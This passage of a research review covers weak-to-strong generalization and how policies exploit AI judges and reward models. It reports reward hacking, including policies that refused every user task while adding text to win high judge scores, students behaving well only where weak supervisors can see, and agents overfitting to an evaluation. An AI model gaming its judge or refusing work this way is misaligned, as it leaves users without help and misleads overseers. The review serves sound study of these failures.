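The theorems relate the size of the gain to disagreement between student and supervisor, but they don't show what makes a student disagree where the supervisor is wrong. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three possible causes in simple models.

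In the first case, the teacher has learned some of the noise in its own training data. Both models are linear, with a penalty that keeps their coefficients small, and the teacher's penalty is too weak. The student learns from the teacher's labels on new examples and can remove some of the noise with its own penalty. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above its best value, the student can never do better than the teacher. If the teacher underestimates every effect, the student will too, because its own penalty can only shrink the estimates further.

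A student can also have a penalty that suits the task better, shrinking mainly the coefficients that matter little instead of shrinking all of them equally. Such a student can beat even a teacher with the best possible uniform penalty. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pre-training could give a real model this advantage.

The third possibility involves small neural networks and a task that combines an easy part, specific to that task, with a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. This does little damage because the student has already learned the hard part in pre-training and needs only the easy part from the teacher. Similarly, a weak teacher might teach a medical model what counts as an urgent case, while the model's knowledge of disease comes from pre-training.

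### Misleading backgrounds

A teacher may also learn a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually gives the right answer for the wrong reason. If most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background. It then fails on photographs of cows in deserts.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2026), in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?*, find that a student's advantage over its teacher depends on how common this minority is in the data that trained the teacher and in the data the teacher labels. In their linear theory, the student always beats its teacher if the minority's share is the same in both sets and there are enough labelled examples. As the shares move apart, the advantage shrinks with the square of the difference and can disappear, no matter how many examples the teacher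 labels.

A fitted model is most accurate near the average of the data it learned from. The teacher's errors therefore largely balance out across the student's data when that data has the same mixture as the teacher's training data, but a different mixture leaves a consistent error for the student to learn.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, including one where the background usually matches the type of bird. When the teacher's training data had very few minority examples, students beat the teacher if their own data were just as unbalanced, but their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. Collecting more rare cases can therefore backfire if a biased teacher labels them. These results compare students with their teachers, so they don't show how much less the students would have relied on the spurious correlation if they had been trained on correct labels.

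Liu and colleagues also retrained the student on the images it was most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When a biased teacher had labelled balanced data, this selection dropped minority images especially often, which brought the mix of groups closer to the teacher's. Accuracy on the worst group also rose on average, by about 21% in relative terms on the bird images and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets. Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer of each model, so fine-tuning a whole model may give different results.

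### Would a stronger student copy more?

The most important objection to these encouraging results, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a sufficiently capable student could learn to predict its teacher. With unlimited data, the student fits the teacher's labels best by reproducing them, mistakes included, and PGR falls to zero. A student that understands people well might learn what a human supervisor would say instead of what is true.

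Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which seems to contradict this. But those students had little reason to know what mistakes a small language model makes, whereas pre-training on human writing shows a model many human mistakes. The experiment that put the teacher's verdict in the question shows what happens when the teacher's labels are easy to predict. Human errors are probably between these two cases in predictability, because some, such as common misconceptions, are easy to predict and others, such as slips of the pen, are not.

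Burns and colleagues give a second reason for caution, which is that their students had probably seen similar questions with good answers during pre-training. A model that has to go beyond human knowledge would have no such examples. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, since its students had seen no labels during pre-training and still beat AlexNet.

Later methods give the student more to copy than a single label. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that this kind of training reaches its optimum when the student matches the weak teacher, or a target derived from it. It proposes guiding the student in the direction the teacher changed during its own training, without making the teacher's behaviour the goal.

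Real training can stop well short of that optimum. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a student on mathematics with a small expert as its teacher, then tested it on other subjects:

| Model | Graduate-level science questions | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small expert | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student before training | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 54.4 | 25.9 |
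| Student after a modified method | 56.5 | 27.0 |

The student overtook its teacher in science. On instructions it fell 0.4 points below its own starting level, which the paper attributes to the expert's limitations. That drop is too small to be strong evidence, but the modified method avoided it.

### Good behaviour only where the teacher can see

Average accuracy can also hide where a student's mistakes occur. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, asked whether a student might behave well on cases its teacher understands and badly on the rest. A weak teacher labelled which answer in each pair was more harmless, and the student learned from 4,000 of these labels. The researchers trained one copy of each student on harmlessness alone and other copies with a conflicting second goal. In one version, an extra term in the loss rewarded the student for preferring the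 harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. In another, the student also learned from 4,000 human judgements of helpfulness.

They then looked at the cases that a student judged correctly without the conflict but wrongly with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these cases in which the strong model knows the right answer and the weak one doesn't. They counted a model as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%.

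Some of the losses occurred in this area in almost all the experiments, which used models from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3. The score rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Adding an intermediate model between the two lowered the score somewhat.

The word "deception" implies an intention that the experiment doesn't demonstrate. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels are close to even and push the student only weakly in either direction, so a small conflicting reward can decide the outcome even if the student doesn't know where the teacher's blind spots are.

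The score also needs a baseline. Suppose the teacher doesn't know 40% of the cases that a student would otherwise judge correctly. If the conflict caused mistakes at random, the score would be about 40%. A stronger student knows more that its teacher doesn't, so its score would be higher even if its mistakes were random. The rise in score with the capability gap is therefore weak evidence that students' mistakes concentrate in cases the teacher doesn't know. The practical problem remains, though, because the teacher can't detect mistakes in those cases.

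### Confident mistakes

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for similar mistakes without adding a conflicting goal. They trained Llama models on two human preference datasets, hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. A weak model learned from human labels and then relabelled new pairs of answers, and a stronger model was trained on those pairs. Each model learned either by imitating preferred answers or by reinforcement learning.

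They gave each model a confidence score for every test pair. The score is above 0.5 if the model finds the words of the answer people preferred more probable, and below 0.5 if it finds the other answer's words more probable. They counted an error by the student as a confident mistake in a blind spot if its score was below 0.25 while the teacher's was between 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives these mistakes as a share of all the student's errors:

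| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

When the dataset and the kind of teacher were the same, students trained by reinforcement learning always had the higher share of confident mistakes. The kind of teacher that led to the highest share varied by dataset.

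To find a warning sign, Osooli and colleagues split the error into bias (how far the average prediction is from the truth), variance (how widely predictions are spread) and the covariance between two models' predictions. The variance of the student's scores followed the share of confident mistakes most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight combinations and 0.89 without the most extreme one. The covariance between student and teacher had a correlation of only 0.60 with that share.

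Part of this result follows from the definitions. If all of a student's scores lie close to 0.5, it can't make a confident mistake, and its variance is low. The teacher's blind spots are also very broad here, because a score leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75 only if the model assigns one answer's words, on average, at least three times the probability of the other's. A teacher that reliably scores the right answer higher, but by a smaller margin, still counts as unsure.

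Osooli and colleagues call their findings exploratory. They had no students trained on correct labels, so the table shows where students were confidently wrong but not how many of those mistakes came from the teacher. They also didn't test whether reducing the variance would prevent the mistakes.

### An attempt with newer models

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents search for better ways to train a strong student on weak labels. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared a forum and could submit their work to an evaluation server, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* explains. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes the test, in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to judge chat answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached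 a PGR of 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

On these two small models, the student did almost as well as with correct labels. But when Anthropic applied the winning method to a larger model, a production version of Claude Sonnet, it found no statistically significant gain, according to gentic.news.

The way the agents found their method may explain part of the difference. Calculating PGR requires correct labels, so every score gave the agents information that a real weak supervisor would not have. Over hundreds of hours, they could adapt their method to one teacher, one student and one dataset. Anthropic thinks the main difficulty for such research is designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting to them.

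## Whether a better judge gives a better model

The obvious remedy for a judge's errors is a more accurate judge. Researchers test this remedy by changing only the judge and keeping the policy, the prompts and the training method fixed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a gold reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled the answers used to train smaller reward models, then scored the policies trained with those smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller models kept rising. Wang notes in a review of this work that policies trained with larger reward models over-optimized less, whereas a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

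### Seven judges for one small policy

Wang's own experiments on school mathematics cover 12 pairings of a policy with an AI judge. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a judge that guesses.

The half-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy, trained with seven judges for at least 150 steps. In the table, depth of exploitation is how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers rose from its initial level towards 100%.

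| Judge | AUC before training | Held-out answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after 150 steps | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 99% |
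| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 98% |

Policies trained with better judges lost less accuracy, and their final accuracy followed almost the same order as the judges' AUC. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy stayed at 61% accuracy with the strongest Qwen2.5 judge but fell to 43% with the weakest. Across all 12 pairings, AUC and depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

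Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were ordinary solutions with a mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution in which every step was right until the final sum, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

A judge might resist exploitation because it is skilled, or because it is more skilled than the policy. In the first case, a good judge stays good as policies improve, but in the second, developers have to keep improving the judge too. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

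Wang measures the lead as

lead = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, it is about 1.5. If the lead decided the outcome, the first judge should have held out at least as long as the second. Instead, the smaller policy got halfway to complete exploitation 3.5 times sooner, and the final depth was 82% compared with 41%.

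This counts against the lead, but the 12 pairings can't settle the question. With only two policies, the lead is the logit of the AUC minus one of two constants, so skill and lead mostly rise and fall together. The lead correlated with depth at −0.30. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so skill and lead may be equally good predictors.

Wang also did not have a judge clearly weaker than its policy. The only smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with 61% for the policy, and it came from a different model family. Its results also show that AUC has limits. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B both had an AUC of 0.70 with the larger policy, yet the policy exploited the Qwen judge to a depth of 98% and the Llama judge to 80%.

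Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. On the first eight pairings, one of eight candidate measurements predicted depth with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang chose this measurement before testing it on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly, while the new measurement put one pair in the wrong order. A random guess ranks three judges correctly one time in six, so the test didn't show which predictor is better.

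### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can give its score immediately or write out its reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two using the design of Gao and colleagues. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge and scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. The other judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to reproduce its scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning and then went through a round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

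Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies reached the maximum training score of 9, but the gold reward eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this fall and allowed a higher peak in gold reward. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

With the reasoning judges, the gold reward kept rising. How well a judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test did not predict this. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level:

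| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's gold reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | high |

Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote about 40 tokens before scoring led to more exploitation than one that wrote about 200, and both did worse than the judge that wrote almost 1,000.

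When the researchers read more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that every one declined the user's task and added text that led AI judges to rate the refusal highly. The gold reward had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably when the policies learned strategies like this one. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against such refusals did not work.

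The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 scored the public benchmark Arena-Hard, the same 8-billion-parameter policy got 89.6% in creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5, and 39.1% on the harder prompts. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers got 90.8% and 86.2%. The two Qwen policies did not reach this level on Arena-Hard.

### When the evaluator has the same blind spot

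A developer needs an evaluator to establish that a judge's blind spot did not carry over to the model. An evaluator that makes the same mistake as the judge will find no error even when the model has learned it.

Suppose that one medical assistant trains with a correct judge and another with a judge that accepts wrong doses if the answer is persuasive enough. Two evaluators then score both assistants. Each accepts every right dose and rejects ordinary wrong ones, but they differ in how often a persuasive wrong answer gets past them:

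| | Trained with correct judge | Trained with flawed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong dose, persuasive | 0% | 45% |
| Wrong dose, ordinary | 10% | 5% |
| Score from an evaluator that accepts 90% of persuasive wrong answers | 90% | 90.5% |
| Score from an evaluator that accepts 10% of them | 90% | 54.5% |

According to the first evaluator, the flawed judge did no harm at all.

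In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the judges that led to high gold rewards had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. They may have picked up its weaknesses too, so that a strategy that worked on the training judge also worked on the gold judge. Judges that learned only its scores probably had more weaknesses of their own, and exploiting those would not have worked on the gold judge. This would explain why policies trained with them received lower gold rewards, though the researchers did not test it.

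An evaluator from a different model family gives some protection, but perhaps less as the training judge improves. Wang gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges sometimes did, although a few of these were right answers that the answer-checking program had misread. To fool a good judge, a wrong answer may have to be convincing in a way that also works on other judges.

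Wang's gold reward came from an answer key, so a solution's persuasiveness could not affect it. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers need to read samples of the answers even when every automatic score is rising.

### The same test score, different policies

Several other studies have found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, screened 52 judges on medical answers and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies. They averaged the results from three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to rely less on any one evaluator. They measured agreement using F1, which is high only when a judge credits most of the criteria that deserve credit and few that don't.

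Very weak judges produced clearly worse models, but among stronger judges, a higher F1 did not reliably lead to a better model. LFM2 24B had an F1 of 0.54 on hard medical questions, and training with it left the smallest policy well below its starting level. Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B had F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.76, yet the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 0.34 with both. The same policy ended below its starting level when trained with Qwen3 8B, which also had an F1 of about 0.76. In that run the policy was grading itself, so shared mistakes may have contributed, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

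The researchers conclude that cheap judges can be good enough. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged across the medical, legal and financial tests, training with Gemma 4 26B produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each test. But the researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy with Opus or the other two evaluators, so they can't say how much better such a policy would have been.

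Improving a judge's test score can make the model it trains worse. In work by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning made a mathematics checker more accurate on a fixed test set, but the policy learned to exploit it. On one training dataset, performance dropped from 58.7 to 55.5.

One reason for such results is that judges are tested on different answers from those they grade in training. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and from other models. The one trained on no policy answers ranked 76% of pairs from other models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked 63% of pairs from other models correctly and 66% of pairs from the policy. A benchmark made of other models' answers would score the first reward model higher, although it was less accurate on the policy's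 answers, which are the ones that matter in training.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error: rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. *VerifyBench* (2025) tested checkers on about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics and science. Specialized checkers were accurate but often failed to recognize correct answers in unfamiliar wording, while larger general models accepted more varied answers at a higher risk of false positives. Even if two such checkers have the same accuracy, a policy can avoid the wording that the specialized checker rejects, but it can exploit the general model by producing wrong answers that it accepts.

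### The spread of the scores

Accuracy measures whether a judge ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. Suppose one reward model scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Both are perfectly accurate if that is the right order. A simple reinforcement learning method gives each answer an advantage equal to its score minus the average score of the others. The best answer then has an advantage of 0.4 with the first reward model and 0.02 with the second, so training with the second favours it one-twentieth as strongly.

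Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores for the policy's answers, raised to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model may give one policy's answers widely different scores and another's nearly equal ones. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor one for another, and Razin and colleagues also found this in their training experiments.

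One test of the theory used a trusted reward model as the true reward, and a copy that ranked every answer in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate copy than with reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of its answers correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one of the inaccurate reward models even worked better than training with the true reward. But with longer training, the inaccurate reward models reached their limit sooner, and the policy's score under the true reward could start to fall.

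Across the six reward models, improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general result, because one of the six was the copy that the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which cancels much of the effect of compressing them into a narrow range, but it can't separate answers that have the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares using the same judge to mark each criterion true or false with using it to rate each criterion from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings tested, but policies trained on them did better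 in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings produced fewer ties, so more groups of answers gave the policy something to learn from. The gains were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a weaker judge, policies trained on ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons.

### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Accuracy also counts every error equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors make no difference and a few speed up learning.

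An error is usually harmless if the judge scores the answer below the policy's current average, because training pushes the policy away from that answer however wrong the score is. The exception is an error on the best answer. An error on a very rare answer is also harmless for a while, but the proof covers only a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. This is consistent with the rare trick that dominates under strong optimization pressure.

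Helpful errors arise because training reinforces common answers faster than rare ones. In the simplest case, the push on an answer is

probability × (score − average score).

Suppose 1% of the medical assistant's answers give the right dose with a clear explanation and score 1. Another 30% give the right dose without an explanation and score 0.8, and the remaining 69% are wrong and score −1. The average score is −0.44. The push toward each kind of answer is its share of the answers times how far its score is above the average. That is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the correct answers without an explanation and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for those with one, which is about 26 times smaller. The policy soon gives almost only correct answers without explanations, and it then takes a long time to start explaining them.

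Suppose the judge mistakenly scores the unexplained answers −1. Only the explained ones are then above average, so the policy moves straight towards them. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. By the same reasoning, a judge that gives a bad but common answer a middling score can slow the policy's progress, even if it never scores that answer above the best one.

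One experiment used prompts with two formatting requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half marks for meeting only one could lead Qwen3-1.7B to learn just the easy one, while giving marks only for meeting both let it learn both. In some cases, the opposite happened. Partial credit is useful when the model almost never meets every requirement, since it would otherwise earn almost nothing.

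These ideas have so far only slightly improved predictions of training results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the policies improved. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

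An earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), went further and found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones, for the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers. The study used one dataset and one type of reward model, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. Differences in the spread of scores, rather than accuracy itself, could also explain the pattern.

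### Where accuracy does predict the result

In other experiments, better judges reliably gave better models. *PRIME* (2026) tested checkers on mathematics and engineering problems, then used some of them in training. The checkers' accuracy explained 94% of the variation in final scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy and 92% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger policy's score rose from 24.8% to 47.1% with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, and to 42.2% with Qwen3-4B.

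*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studied instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, but had an AI judge mark the responses against a checklist. With the same checklist, stronger judges produced better policies. The checklist also mattered. When it contained exactly the requirements in the prompt, a better judge added little, with the policy reaching 85.9% under GPT-OSS-20B and 86.6% under the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

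Both studies used tasks with definite right answers, as did Wang, who also found that better judges did less harm. The studies in which a judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality mostly used open-ended tasks, where accuracy is itself measured by another model's opinion. This difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results, but Huang and colleagues' checker is an exception, and nobody has compared the two kinds of task with the same judges. None of these studies supports a general level of accuracy above which a judge is safe to use.

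A more specific test can be useful for open-ended tasks too. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models detect a small but important change in a question, such as "RAM" becoming "ROM". Given one of the two questions and the right answers to both, reward models picked the matching answer 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while people managed 83%. The researchers then repaired this blind spot, instead of raising average accuracy, by training a reward model on such pairs. A policy trained with that reward model gave more useful answers than one trained with a standard reward model.

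### Averaging several judges

Combining judges is another way to reduce error. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts with five judges in turn, all using the same rubrics. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 after. Its strengths varied with the judge. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 led to better communication and GPT-4o-mini to better handling of uncertainty.

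Averaging two judges did not combine these strengths. The policy scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.307 with their average.

Under the reweighting formula, averaging judges' scores reduces a bias only if some of the judges don't share it. In the earlier example, a flaw in 5% of starting answers earns a bonus of 0.5 and rises to 28% at β = 4. If only one of two judges gives the bonus, the average bonus is 0.25 and the flaw rises to 12.5%. If every judge gives it, the average stays at 0.5 and the flaw still reaches 28%, whether there are two judges or a hundred.

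Liu, Harrington and colleagues did better by using disagreement between judges. When two judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale, the researchers gave the answer the average reward of the rest of its group, so it had no effect on training. This raised the score of the Gemini and DeepSeek pair from 0.307 to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, with more weight given to the more certain rating. On graduate-level science questions, the same approach scored 0.412, not significantly different from the best single judge's 0.406.

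The medical gain may be partly luck. The researchers chose the cut-off using a subset of the HealthBench test, where the score was 0.330 at the chosen value but 0.301 and 0.273 at the values on either side. Both are lower than the 0.314 scored without dropping any answers. The confidence intervals include variation from the choice of test prompts but not from repeating the training.

Shared errors also survive this filter, because judges that make the same mistake agree. The policy's answers grew longer with all four judges for which the researchers report length, from an average of 1,610 characters before training to between 3,016 and 4,742 afterward. Two judges that both reward padding would agree about a padded answer, so the filter would not remove it. A direct penalty for length worked better, cutting the average with GPT-4o-mini from 3,869 characters to 1,815 without lowering the score.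 The filter can also remove useful information, as when only one judge notices that an answer is dangerous.

Whether the padding showed in the scores could depend on how long an answer the evaluation allowed. With room for long answers, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.322, well above its starting level. On the subset, where the test cut answers off at about 1,000 tokens, it scored 0.208, below the starting policy's 0.266.

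### Changing the rubric at every step

If a policy exploits a judge because the same criteria earn the same reward at every step, varying the criteria should make exploitation harder. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold reward.

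The table shows the gold reward of an 8-billion-parameter policy on separate medical and science tests, at its highest point and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

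Dropout barely changed how good the policy became, but it slowed the later decline. On science, the gold reward fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. On medicine, however, the late score was slightly lower with 60% of the criteria removed than with the full rubric. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than either dropout setting. But a developer needs a gold judge to find the peak, and this one cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

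It is not obvious why dropout works. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the answers' relative advantages unchanged on average, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion is still rewarded. But dropout adds noise, and the most to answers whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. An answer that is better in many small ways keeps its lead whichever criteria remain. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

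Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria all reward a well-organized answer and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raised the gold reward further in both fields and at all three model sizes.

Dropout does not eliminate the judge's own mistakes. In medicine, the training judge gave credit that the gold judge did not give on 40.4% of all criteria when the policy trained with the full rubric, and on 37.2% when it trained with half the criteria removed. Dropout also can't restore a quality that no criterion mentions. The gold judge scored answers against a rubric too, so it could not detect the loss of a quality that both the training and test rubrics left out.
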